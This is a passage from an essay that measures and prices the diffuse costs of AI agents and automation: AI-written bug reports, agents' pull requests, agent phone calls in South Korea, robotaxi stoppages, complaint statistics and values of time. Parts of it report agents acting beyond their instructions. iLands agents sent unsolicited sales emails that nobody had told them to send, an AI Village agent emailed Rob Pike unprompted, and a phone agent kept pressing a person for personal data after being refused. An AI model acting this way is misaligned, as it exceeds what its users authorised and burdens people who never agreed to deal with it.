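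People often advise Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. He rejects this in *ignore the slop* (2026), because the reported flaws are real and ignoring them would leave users exposed. Anthropic recently found one of high severity, according to his weekly email of 14 November 2026. As of May, curl hadn't published a flaw that serious since October 2023. A report that takes a day of the maintainers' time can therefore be worth far more than that to the people who use some thirty billion copies of curl. A charge based only on the maintainers' time would deter some reports worth having.

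The work imposed on maintainers still keeps them from doing other work. Stenberg struggles to find time to develop curl at all, and in May he wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

### Code written by agents

Agents also send finished code. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing software projects, people propose a change by opening a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Most studies report how many pull requests get merged. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 that people had made with Claude Code across 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the 567, about 46% without changes and about 38% after revision. The merge rate depends heavily on the agent. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot.

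*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that earlier studies found projects merge agents' pull requests less often than people's. This held even when one study compared requests from the same authors in the same projects. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), merge rates for agents' pull requests rose and fell over four quarters, peaking at 68.2%.

A merge rate is a poor measure of maintainers' work, because a maintainer can close a bad pull request in seconds and spend an afternoon on a good one. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers more than 33,000 pull requests and finds that the unmerged ones were most often abandoned, with little or no human attention before they were closed. Abandoned pull requests take reviewers hardly any time, but some of the code may have been useful. When reviewers did engage, most rejections were for duplicates,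 failed builds and unwanted features.

Rejections also shouldn't all be counted as agents' mistakes. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 cases and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejections. Another 31.2% resulted from constraints in the project's workflow, and the rest had no visible reason.

Agents' code now gets reviewed about as often as people's. The share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, compared with about 14% for people, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). The higher review rate is probably good for the software, but it adds to the work already created by the growing number of pull requests. Bots do some of the reviewing, and the figures don't measure how long reviews take. They also don't separate strangers'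 pull requests from those that developers had agents write for their own projects, where the developers chose the extra work.

At curl, pull requests made partly with AI rose steeply in the autumn of 2026. Their quality was uneven, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agents had written. The project limited every contributor, including those who don't use AI, to two open pull requests at a time.

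The same wave also brought curl contributors it needed. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 21 November 2026 that curl had merged code from more than 200 contributors that year, more than in any earlier year, and that five of the fourteen who had made ten or more accepted changes were newcomers. He thinks AI gave many of them the help and confidence to take part. He now spends more time reviewing, but on balance he is glad of the change.

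### Job applications

Employers have often treated a carefully tailored cover letter as a sign of an able and interested applicant, because it takes effort to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimated how much employers valued that sign on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job post. Employers were willing to pay a good deal more for a worker who had sent a tailored application before chatbots arrived, but not afterwards.

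Galdin and Silbert modeled how this affects who gets hired. In their model, workers put effort into their applications and employers use the applications to estimate ability. They fitted the model to the data and simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written applications. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability got hired 19% less often than before chatbots, and those in the bottom fifth got hired 14% more often.

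Much of that is a transfer from one group of workers to another. The real loss is to employers, who get worse work for their money, and the hours that applicants save on writing partly offset it. The simulation is also an extreme case, since letters may still carry some information. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied a letter-writing tool that a large freelance platform gave its users. After the launch, the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer replied fell by 51%, so fit still mattered somewhat. Employers began to rely more on applicants' work history, which doesn't harm applicants who have one but makes it harder for beginners to get work with a good letter.

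Neither study measured how long employers spend reading applications. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, 45% more than a year earlier. At ten seconds each, reading just the additional 3,400 or so applications a minute would take about 570 people working around the clock. But software rejects many applications before anyone reads them, and a weak job market would also have led people to apply for more jobs, even without AI.

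### Papers and error reports

Scientific conferences have a similar problem, but their reviewers are largely the same people as their authors. Nature reported in November 2025 that the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, had received 19,490 papers for its 2026 meeting, compared with about 11,600 the year before. Reviewers wrote 75,800 reviews. Assuming each took three hours, the total was about 227,000 hours, equivalent to more than a hundred people working full-time for a year.

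Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, classed 21% of those reviews as entirely AI-written, but only 1% of the papers. If those figures are roughly right, papers written entirely by AI account for little of the growth. AI may have helped people finish more papers, and the field was growing anyway. Reviewers with too much to read seem to be passing some of the work to chatbots, and authors get worse reviews as a result.

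Since October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint archive arXiv has accepted survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has reviewed them. Its moderators were getting hundreds of surveys a month and partly blamed AI for making them so easy to write. The rule also delays good surveys written without AI.

Even a single author can face this problem. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist who has long paid readers for finding errors in his books, temporarily stopped accepting reports in November 2026, according to the small news site Newsroom America. Readers using language models were producing reports faster than he could check them. As at curl, many of the reported errors may well have been real.

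### Emails from agents looking for work

*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes iLands as a platform where people set up agents that look for paid work online and use the earnings to pay for their own computing. In September 2026 these agents were emailing journalists, lawyers and academics with offers such as checking the facts in an article for $20. Unlike maintainers, who get some useful reports in return for their time, the people who received these emails mostly got nothing.

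Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness, counted about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research. This makes a message harder to dismiss at a glance, and may make him slower to trust strangers who have actually read his work. At twenty seconds each, forty emails would take about thirteen minutes. Koebler gives no total for all recipients.

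Such emails can be profitable even if very few lead to a sale. Suppose one in 10,000 leads to a $20 job. If each email takes twenty seconds of a recipient's time, and that time is worth $15 an hour, the recipients together lose about $830 worth of time. The agent's owner still profits if sending the 10,000 emails and doing the job cost less than $20 in total.

The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo. Tang's review found that nobody had told the agents to send these emails, but he accepted that the burden on recipients was "just as real". iLands added an unsubscribe link and said it was looking at rate limits and ways to stop several agents from writing to the same person. Recipients can use an unsubscribe link only after the first email has arrived, and it stops emails from only one platform.

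AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI models share a group chat and pursue goals that the organisers set, provides a rare count of the emails that agents send. The organisers could count them because they ran the accounts, whereas a recipient sees only one inbox. They found that the agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the addresses were invented, so those messages wasted nobody's time. Later, in December 2025, the goal was to perform random acts of kindness, and on Christmas Day one of the agents sent a thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike was furious, and after he complained, the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

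### Phone calls from AI assistants

A phone call occupies someone immediately and keeps the next caller on hold, whereas an email can be answered later. According to *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (Nam, 2026), an agent app called Pickle attracted more than 400,000 monthly users in South Korea in about six weeks after its launch in October 2026. Pickle books restaurant tables and calls customer service centres, and its ability to use the phone is a large part of its appeal.

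By late November, South Korea's three mobile carriers and Naver, its largest web portal, had restricted calls from AI agents. *고객님, AI세요?* (안, 2026) explains that they did so because staff can't tell whether the customer authorised the agent, and because some agents repeat themselves or ask needless questions while other customers wait. Staff may still answer an agent's general enquiry, but if it requires an identity check, they ring the customer directly. The enquiry then takes two calls, and the customer still has to speak to staff.

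Offices get these calls too. A recruiter quoted by 김 (2026), in *회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다*, got one from an applicant's assistant, which asked whether an interview could be moved and hung up once told it could. The recruiter's main complaint was that the applicant seemed not to care enough to phone personally. Another person refused to discuss personal data with an agent, which then kept repeating the same question. The Korea Times' *When AI fails* (2026) includes calls from AI assistants among the burdens that automation leaves to women in South Korea's call centres.

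Restrictions have since spread beyond phone calls. At the start of December, Naver barred Pickle from its platform, and Musinsa, a fashion retailer, announced limits on automated services acting for customers, according to IANS's *Controversy surrounding AI agents grows in S. Korea*. Both companies cited trust and user protection rather than congestion. Unlike curl's limit on pull requests, these rules affect only people who use agents, though some of them may find it hard to speak on the phone themselves.

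None of these accounts gives the number of calls or the time they take. The number is likely to grow, because SK Telecom, one of the three carriers that restrict agents' calls, plans to launch its own government-backed agent in mid-December to make calls for users. The company's existing AI service has more than 10 million users a month, about 25 times as many as Pickle. If each of them had an agent make one three-minute call a month, people would spend 500,000 hours a month answering those calls. Many of the calls would replace ones that users would have made themselves, and call centres could even save time if agents learn to get to the point faster than people do.

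## Complaint data, and the record of robotaxis

Most people who lose time to an agent keep no record of it, but some complain to a city hotline, a regulator or an ombudsman, and those bodies publish totals. These totals are an appealing measure of diffuse harm because they come from the people harmed. Like incident counts, however, they depend on how readily people report a problem as well as how often it occurs. They also depend on how many people encounter each problem.

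If robotaxis block a traffic lane half as often as before, but a new city app makes the people stuck behind them four times as likely to complain, the city receives twice as many complaints.

### Estimating the reporting rate from duplicates

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separated the reporting rate from the number of problems using only city records. Their main data were requests to New York's parks department about street trees. Several people may report the same hanging branch, and the department logs the later reports as duplicates. Once the first report establishes that the branch is there, the speed at which duplicates follow shows how readily people in that area report problems of this kind.

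The researchers assume that reports about one problem arrive independently, at a steady average rate. They count duplicate reports of each problem from the first report until the department inspects or fixes the tree, or for a maximum of 100 days. In the simplest version of the model, the reporting rate for one kind of problem is the total number of duplicates divided by the total number of days over which they were counted.

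If people report each problem at a rate of 0.1 reports a day and problems last ten days, each problem gets one report on average. Some get several, though, and about 37% (e⁻¹) get none. Out of 100 such problems, the city therefore hears of about 63. It also receives about 37 duplicate reports during the time those problems last after their first report, which totals roughly 370 days. Dividing 37 by 370 gives the true rate, 0.1 a day. At that rate, about 63% of problems (1 − e⁻¹) are reported, so dividing 63 by 0.63 gives the true number of problems, 100.

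Including the first reports would overstate the reporting rate. The 63 known problems lasted a total of 630 days and generated 100 reports, or 0.16 a day, but this calculation omits the 37 problems that nobody reported.

The step from 63 to 100 also needs a figure for how long problems last. If they last 30 days, people report 95% of them at the same rate, and 63 known problems imply only about 66. A problem that nobody reports may well last longer than one that somebody does, since no crew comes to fix it. Liu and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty by estimating the average wait for a first report, which is one divided by the rate:

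| Problem with a street tree | Days to first report, Manhattan | Days to first report, Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Illegal damage | 15.9 | 30.7 |
| Roots, sewers or pavement | 111.3 | 221.2 |

People report hazards faster than other problems. But some neighbourhoods report the same kind of problem three times as fast as others, and in New York the faster ones tend to be denser, richer and whiter, with more college graduates. A simple count of reports would not reveal this, because the areas that report fastest had, if anything, slightly fewer reported problems per tree. More than 900,000 reports from Chicago show similar gaps between neighbourhoods.

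Real reports are less regular than those in the worked example. About two thirds of the problems in the New York data drew no duplicate reports, more than a steady reporting rate would predict, and the model had to allow for this. The method suits public problems that strangers come across separately, but works poorly for bedbugs in a flat, where the people affected talk to each other.

A stalled robotaxi is in public view, but it is usually gone within minutes. At 0.1 reports a day, people would report about one in 1,400 ten-minute blockages. A car stuck across a busy junction annoys far more people per minute than a cracked pavement, so the true rate must be much higher, but even at a hundred times that rate, people would report only about 7% of blockages. Few of those reports would have duplicates, and the city would have to work out whether two calls about a white Jaguar on the same corner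 were about one stoppage or two.

### When one household files most of the complaints

Duplicate reports are informative only if they come from different people. The parks department gave Liu and colleagues anonymised caller details so they could remove repeat reports by the same person. Without that step, one persistent caller could make all the residents of a neighbourhood look eager to report.

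The economists Eli Dourado and Raymond Russell examined noise complaints at American airports in a 2016 paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. At Reagan National Airport in Washington, about 19 complaints a day came from a single house in 2015, nearly four fifths of the airport's total. If its residents had moved away, most of the complaints would have stopped without any change in flight routes.

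This is good evidence against using the number of complaints to measure how much noise there is or how many people it bothers, but it doesn't show that the noise bothers only one house. The Federal Aviation Administration later surveyed more than 10,000 people living near 20 airports. About two thirds of those at the noise level the agency has long used as its threshold for significant exposure were highly annoyed, and most of them presumably never filed a complaint. Counting complainants instead of complaints keeps one persistent caller from inflating the total, but it still misses the people who are bothered and don't complain.

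Robotaxi depots could easily produce the same pattern, since the same few neighbours hear the cars every night, as in the Santa Monica dispute that has reached court. But a stalled robotaxi mostly delays different people each time. Few of them have reason to complain repeatedly, so the total number of complaints about blocked traffic is more likely to be too low than to be inflated by one household.

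### What robotaxi records count

The most complete records of robotaxis are the crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Some of the crashes are very minor. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report from February 2026, when a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove over a flat piece of wood in Austin, Texas, at 20 miles an hour, injuring nobody. But a robotaxi that blocks a junction for half an hour without touching anything doesn't generate a crash report.

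Crash reports are much more useful when combined with mileage. Waymo's researchers combined the two in a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than expected from human drivers in the same places. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the crash reports are public. If the figure is even roughly right, robotaxis spare other road users some serious harm, which a tally of blocked lanes doesn't include.

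The best-known tally comes from San Francisco, where transport and fire officials documented dozens of cases of robotaxis stopping unexpectedly and impeding traffic in the months before August 2023, when the state approved Waymo's commercial service, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The fire department alone had counted 55 cases that year of robotaxis getting in its crews' way. The record is probably more complete for fire crews than for public transport, because firefighters have good reason to record delays, while passengers on a bus stuck behind a stalled car mostly arrive late without reporting it. If a bus carrying 50 people is held up for six minutes, they lose a total of five hours.

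In November 2024, California's Public Utilities Commission added stoppages to the data that robotaxi operators must submit. These data don't depend on anyone's willingness to complain. Combined with mileage, they could be used to calculate stoppages per million miles, if all the companies define a stoppage the same way. From July 2026, a separate state law lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

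### Austin's dashboard

Texas cities have no power to regulate robotaxis, but Austin keeps a public list of problems with them. Staff compile it from other city departments and from residents' calls to the 3-1-1 service line, and update it most Mondays, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*. The list's categories include nuisance as well as collisions. The city doesn't validate the reports.

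The Texas Tribune (2026) counted 230 entries between 2023 and early March 2026, or six to seven a month. They included near misses, ignored police directions and blocked traffic. The Dallas Observer (2026) reported 31 entries in 2026 by about May, or roughly seven a month. The monthly rate has hardly changed, even though Waymo's service had grown to cover 140 square miles of Austin by January (Audacy, *As autonomous vehicles face growing scrutiny, Tesla, Waymo report new Austin crashes*).

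The cars may now cause fewer problems per mile, or residents may have got used to them and stopped calling to complain. The mix of companies has also changed, since General Motors announced in December 2024 that it was closing Cruise, its robotaxi business. At that time, city records held 73 complaints, and many residents and emergency workers regarded the cars as a nuisance and a traffic hazard, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024).

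Converting the count to a rate would require a mileage figure. If 200 robotaxis each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover about 900,000 miles a month, and seven entries would be about eight per million miles. It would still be hard to tell whether that is a lot, because the dashboard doesn't cover human drivers, who also block lanes and ignore police officers.

The entries also vary widely in seriousness. During a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) classifies this as an AI incident because of the harm to people's safety and the disruption to emergency services. It also mentions robotaxis that disrupted traffic and failed to stop for school buses. The OECD probably would not have added the traffic disruption to its database if the Waymo had not blocked the ambulance.

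Some costs to cities generate no complaints. Police and firefighters in San Antonio have had training on how to handle an unresponsive robotaxi, including how to reach the company and direct cars away from an emergency. If 1,000 of them spent half an hour on it, the training took 500 hours of staff time. That time might be well spent, but it is an external cost of robotaxis.

### The San Francisco power cut

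On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymos stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025). Some halted in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Waymo suspended its service that evening. Its cars were back on the roads the next afternoon (Mission Local, 2025).

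Robotaxis often have instructions to stop and ask a remote operator for help when they are unsure. This is sensible when one car meets a broken traffic light, but when all the cars meet broken lights on the same afternoon, the operators can't keep up with the simultaneous requests. The engineer Philip Koopman blamed the stoppages on this kind of overload, according to Mexico Business News. Even an accurate average rate of stoppages per mile would give little warning of it.

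The power cut also shows that an event can be widely covered but poorly measured. Videos spread within hours and a state inquiry followed, but Fortune couldn't establish how many Waymos had been on the road. Waymo later said its cars had got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times a car got stuck. If there were 100 stoppages, the failure rate would be about 1.4%. If each stoppage held up 30 people for five minutes, the total delay would be 250 hours, though the dark signals would have caused some of that delay anyway.

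Complaint data on delivery robots is at an earlier stage. In Chicago, a resident's petition to pause the city's trial of pavement robots attracted thousands of signatures from late 2025, and the campaign collected accounts of robots that blocked pavements or bumped into people. These accounts help show what goes wrong, especially for wheelchair users and others who can't easily step aside, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because a campaign attracts people with bad experiences and encourages them to report. The obvious measure would be the number of pedestrians blocked or struck per thousand deliveries, which requires the companies' delivery numbers and a record of encounters that doesn't rely on volunteers.

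### Complaints to the US consumer finance bureau

AI tools make it easier to complain about anything, including problems unrelated to AI, and this alone can raise complaint totals. The largest example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which passes Americans' complaints to banks, lenders and credit reporting companies. It received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, about five times as many as in 2022.

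The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) notes that the increase coincided with the spread of language models and AI agents, which it says "empower bad actors to flood the system" with duplicate and spurious complaints. It doesn't estimate how many complaints came from these tools. Before ChatGPT existed, the total was already growing fast, from 352,400 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021. It then grew more slowly, reaching 1.66 million in 2023, and roughly doubled in each of the next two years.

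Splitting the total by subject makes AI look less important. The report gives enough information to work out both halves:

| Subject of complaint | 2019 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reports | about 155,000 | 5.81 million | 38-fold |
| Everything else | about 198,000 | 0.83 million | 4-fold |

A chatbot can write a complaint about a mortgage as easily as one about a credit report. If easier writing were the main cause of the increase, the two kinds of complaint should have grown at more similar rates. Most of the increase seems to have a cause specific to credit reports, although AI could still have increased its effect.

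The surge in complaints has several possible causes. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* quotes the bureau's list, which includes credit repair firms that use complaints as a business tool, social media influencers who urge followers to file, AI tools that act for individuals, and new companies that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* reports that a scam that went viral on TikTok probably contributed in 2025. These causes overlap, since a credit repair firm may use AI to write its letters.

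The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, objects in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that the bureau offered no evidence that abuse was widespread. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026), the center attributes the volume of complaints to persistent errors in credit reports and frustration with the usual ways of disputing them.

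The companies' responses contain evidence for both sides. They closed 40% of credit reporting complaints with non-monetary relief, such as a correction to the consumer's file, which would be unlikely if nearly all the complaints were junk. They also returned about 470,000 complaints of all kinds, roughly 8% of those they received, because they suspected fraud. But a single credit reporting company made more than 90% of these returns, so either it receives far more fraudulent complaints than its competitors or it is much quicker to suspect fraud.

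Since February 2026, the bureau has made people click through three extra pages before filing a complaint, including one with an instruction in capital letters to take credit report errors to the credit reporting company first, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). Consumer advocates expect this to reduce submissions, so a lower total for 2026 would be weak evidence that credit reports had become more accurate or that agents had stopped filing.

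### England's Housing Ombudsman

Another striking series comes from the Housing Ombudsman, who settles disputes between social housing tenants and their landlords in England. The figure most often used to show its growth rose from about 2,600 in 2022–23 to more than 7,000 two years later. But it counts decisions, not complaints. The Housing Ombudsman's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-24* (2025) lists both:

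| Year | Complaints and enquiries received | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 14,903 | 2,138 |
| 2020–21 | 15,914 | 2,185 |
| 2021–22 | 26,259 | 2,618 |
| 2022–23 | 32,126 | 2,641 |
| 2023–24 | 40,945 | 5,465 |

Decisions doubled in 2023–24 because new caseworkers had finished their training. Complaints and enquiries rose by 27% that year. In 2024–25, decisions rose by another 30% to 7,082, but overall volumes rose by only 9%, according to Housing Today's *Housing Ombudsman case determinations up 30% on last year*. Using decisions to measure complaints would suggest that demand had nearly tripled in two years, when it had grown by about 40%.

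The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) puts the Housing Ombudsman's growth at 42% by comparing the 7,082 decisions with a 2022–23 figure of 5,000. The Housing Ombudsman's own accounts show 2,641 decisions for that year. The 5,000 is close to the number of new cases that entered its formal remit, 5,109, so the 42% may come from comparing new cases with decisions.

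The biggest jump in complaints and enquiries, 65%, came in 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released. The Housing Ombudsman's *Annual Complaint Review reports* cite other reasons for the growth, including poor property conditions, changes in the law, and press attention to the death of Awaab Ishak, a toddler who had lived in a mouldy flat. The ombudsman also sought out complaints, holding 26 public meetings in 2023–24, compared with two the year before, to tell residents about their rights. Such outreach deliberately raises the reporting rate, so the extra complaints should not be counted as a deterioration in housing.

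Making it easier or harder to complain can visibly change the number of complaints within months. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies through freedom of information requests. Complaints to the Pensions Ombudsman fell sharply in mid-2023, when its online form was unavailable, and surged when the form came back. The pension schemes' conduct presumably didn't change much over those few weeks.

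AI is a more plausible cause of the most recent increases. Complaints to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which covers English councils, rose by 33% to 27,625 in 2025–26. The growth covered every service area, according to the ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman*. Growth this broad could come from a tool that helps with any complaint or from a general decline in council services, but not from a change to one benefit or planning rule. Rosenbaum found that none of the dozen bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role, although people who work in them often mention it.

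Ombudsmen still upheld a high share of the complaints they investigated in 2024–25, from 71% at the Housing Ombudsman to 86% at the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman. These rates don't rule out the possibility that AI is adding mostly baseless complaints, because they cover only cases that staff had already selected for investigation, and weak complaints may never get that far.

### How many complaints AI writes

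The best estimate of AI's share comes from *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), which examined 687,241 complaints to the CFPB from January 2022 to August 2024. By the end of that period, about 18% appeared to contain AI-written text. The method estimates the share for a whole batch of complaints without identifying which ones AI wrote. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written complaints and 11% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 2.8% of a new batch, then AI wrote about 18% of the batch, since 0.82 × 1% + 0.18 × 11% = 2.8%. The real calculation uses many words.

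This is safer than judging complaints one at a time, because errors about individual writers don't matter as long as the overall word frequencies are right. It can still go wrong if people's vocabulary changes, perhaps because they read a lot of chatbot text. The study also covers only complaints whose text was published, and publishing the text requires the consumer's consent.

The 18% estimate puts a rough limit on how much AI contributed to the rise in complaints in 2024. Applied to that year's 3.19 million complaints, it gives about 574,000 with AI-written text. The total had risen by 1.53 million since 2023, so even if nobody would have sent any of those 574,000 without AI, they would account for less than two fifths of the rise. The true share is probably lower, since many people who used a chatbot would have complained anyway. But the estimate misses people who learned from a chatbot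 that they could complain and then wrote the text themselves. It also stops before 2025, when the total rose by another 3.4 million.

Ombudsmen could estimate, at little cost, what share of the complaints in their archives were written with AI. Some complaints from before ChatGPT look AI-written, so ombudsmen would need to count only the increase above that earlier level, as Cohen-Sasson did with American court complaints.

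AI may also affect whether complaints succeed. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sang and Bae, which combined observational data with experiments and found that complaints drafted with ChatGPT were more likely to win relief. This helps the people who use it, but it makes the share of successful complaints a less reliable guide to how badly companies behave, because the same mistake by a bank may now lead to a refund more often.

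Some of these distortions may improve the data. Rosenbaum suggests, based on the American evidence, that AI may especially help people who are less proficient in English. If they used to complain less than others about the same problems, AI would narrow the gap. Complaint totals would then be harder to compare from year to year but easier to compare between neighbourhoods, which often matters more to a city deciding where to send its inspectors.

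The same tools could soon change the record of robotaxis. Someone stuck behind a stalled car could ask an assistant to identify the company, find the right form and file a report before the car moves. The city would record more blockages. More of them would also have duplicate reports, so the method that Liu and colleagues developed could detect the higher reporting rate and correct for it. The method would fail if one app prompted everybody on the street to report at once, because the reports would no longer be independent. The city would conclude that people report almost every blockage, when they report only the ones the app detects.

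## Putting a price on lost time and annoyance

Even if a city knew how many people each stalled robotaxi had delayed, and for how long, it would still have to decide whether the delay was worth preventing. Prevention costs money, so it helps to express the delay in money too. Economists have several methods for this. No one seems to have published a valuation of the delay that AI agents cause, but older work on traffic, spam and advertising shows how each method would work and where it would go wrong.

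### Minutes multiplied by a price per hour

The simplest method is to estimate the time people lose and multiply it by a price per hour. US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) works through a railway crossing that delays 1,000 cars a day by an average of two minutes. The average car carries 1.52 people, and the department values an hour of personal time at $21.80. Over a year, the delay costs:

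(2/60) hours × 1,000 cars × 1.52 people × $21.80 × 365 days = $403,155

At the same hourly price, the 600 residents who each lost twenty seconds on the town office's booking page lost about $73 between them.

The US Department of Transportation prices working time at what the employer pays for it, including taxes and benefits, and personal time at a fraction of median household income. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) gives several reasons why personal time is usually valued lower. One is that most employees have fixed hours and can't turn a spare fifteen minutes into extra pay. According to Caltrans, California's transport department, federal guidance doubles the price for time spent waiting. Doubling the price of the time lost on the booking page would bring the loss to $145, though watching a page load may be less unpleasant than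 standing at a bus stop.

Valuing lost time at each person's own wage would make an hour of a lawyer's evening count for several times as much as an hour of a cleaner's. Britain's Department for Transport avoids this by applying national averages to time outside work. It argues that investment would otherwise flow to high-income areas.

This method suits measurable delays, such as slow pages, telephone queues and buses stuck behind a robotaxi. Its main bias is that it can count time people would have lost anyway as part of the harm.

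Workslop is AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to fix it. BetterUp, which sells coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers about it in August and September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that 40% had received workslop in the past month and spent just under two hours on each piece. The researchers multiplied that time by respondents' reported salaries and got $186 a month per employee, or over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

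Those two results agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop (4,000 × $186 × 12 = $8.9 million). Averaged over all employees, the monthly cost would be about $74 each.

AB magazine, which the accountancy body ACCA publishes, reported in February 2026 that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender had not used AI. If people send the same number of documents as before, the extra cost is about a sixth of the headline figure, or $31 a month per recipient and $1.5 million a year for the company. But if AI leads people to send reports they would never have written by hand, the full two hours count for those reports. The published figures don't show how often that happens.

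The hours also come from memory, and people may remember an irritating task as taking longer than it did. BetterUp has an incentive to report a large number, since its infographic about the survey also advertises its platform. Workslop is only partly an external cost, because an employer that encourages its staff to use AI also pays for the hours they spend repairing the results. The annoyance falls on the recipients, and some can't easily send the work back because it came from a manager, as it had for 16% of those surveyed.

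### What people spend to protect themselves

If a website owner pays $200 a month to filter out bots, the owner presumably expects unfiltered bots to do at least that much harm. Analysts can estimate a harm from defensive spending by adding up what people spend on protection, subtracting what they would have spent anyway, and adding the harm that still gets through.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so each dollar of revenue cost other people roughly $100. According to the economist Joshua Gans in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), the estimate counted five seconds of a user's time for each spam email that got past the filters. At $25 an hour, that is about 3.5 cents an email, or $14 billion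 a year. Anti-spam technology added another $6.5 billion.

Gans asked around and concluded that people need more like one second to deal with a spam email, which would cut the users' share of the cost to $2.8 billion and the total cost per dollar of spammers' revenue from about $100 to under $50. He also pointed out that the technology figure was a guess, about equal to the annual revenue of the security company Symantec. Other errors make the ratio too low. The costs cover only Americans, while the revenue is worldwide, and revenue overstates what spammers gained because they had expenses. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but the errors would have to be much larger to make spam look worthwhile. The figures are too old to be much of a guide to spam today, though the costs of the iLands agents' emails could easily exceed their benefits by as much.

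Defensive spending usually understates a harm because it leaves out people who can't afford protection. It can also overstate the harm, since a security product that blocks spam may also block viruses. The method fails completely when people protect themselves by withdrawing. Donald Knuth spent nothing when he stopped accepting error reports, so his decision would add nothing to the total, even though readers lost a way to reach him. For AI agents, the method works best for the filters and extra servers that websites buy.

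Rao and Reiley also used the method to estimate what would happen without filters. They calculated that people would get 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion a year, but warned against taking the number literally because most people would give up on email first. Gans put the actual cost at $8 billion to $20 billion a year. He preferred to see it as the price of an email system in which strangers can write to each other, and wondered whether it was worth paying.

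### Asking people to choose

Some harms leave no receipts or log entries. In a stated-preference study, researchers ask people how much they would pay to avoid such a harm, or how much money they would accept to put up with it. Direct questions tend to get careless answers, so researchers usually offer a series of choices instead.

Britain's official values of time come from a study of this kind, described in *New appraisal values of travel time saving and reliability in Great Britain* (Batley, Bates and colleagues, 2017). Suppose researchers ask a traveller who has just made a 40-minute journey whether she would have paid more for one that took 30 minutes. If she would have paid £1 more but not £2, an hour is worth at least £6 but less than £12 to her. By offering thousands of people similar choices with different times and prices, researchers can estimate an average and see how it varies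 with income and the type of trip.

Actual behaviour would be better evidence than survey answers. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025) gives the example of drivers who pay to use the M6 Toll, a motorway in central England, instead of taking a slower free road. But there are few such cases, and they rarely provide enough data. When the department compared the survey answers with the behavioural data it had, the values for business trips were consistent. The values for commuting were also close, but the behavioural estimate was too imprecise to confirm much.

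The main source of bias in willingness-to-pay surveys is that respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. The results also depend on who responds. Dekker, Batley and colleagues (2025), in *Updating the Value of Travel Time*, found that online survey panels tend to give low values because people who place a high value on their time are hard to recruit.

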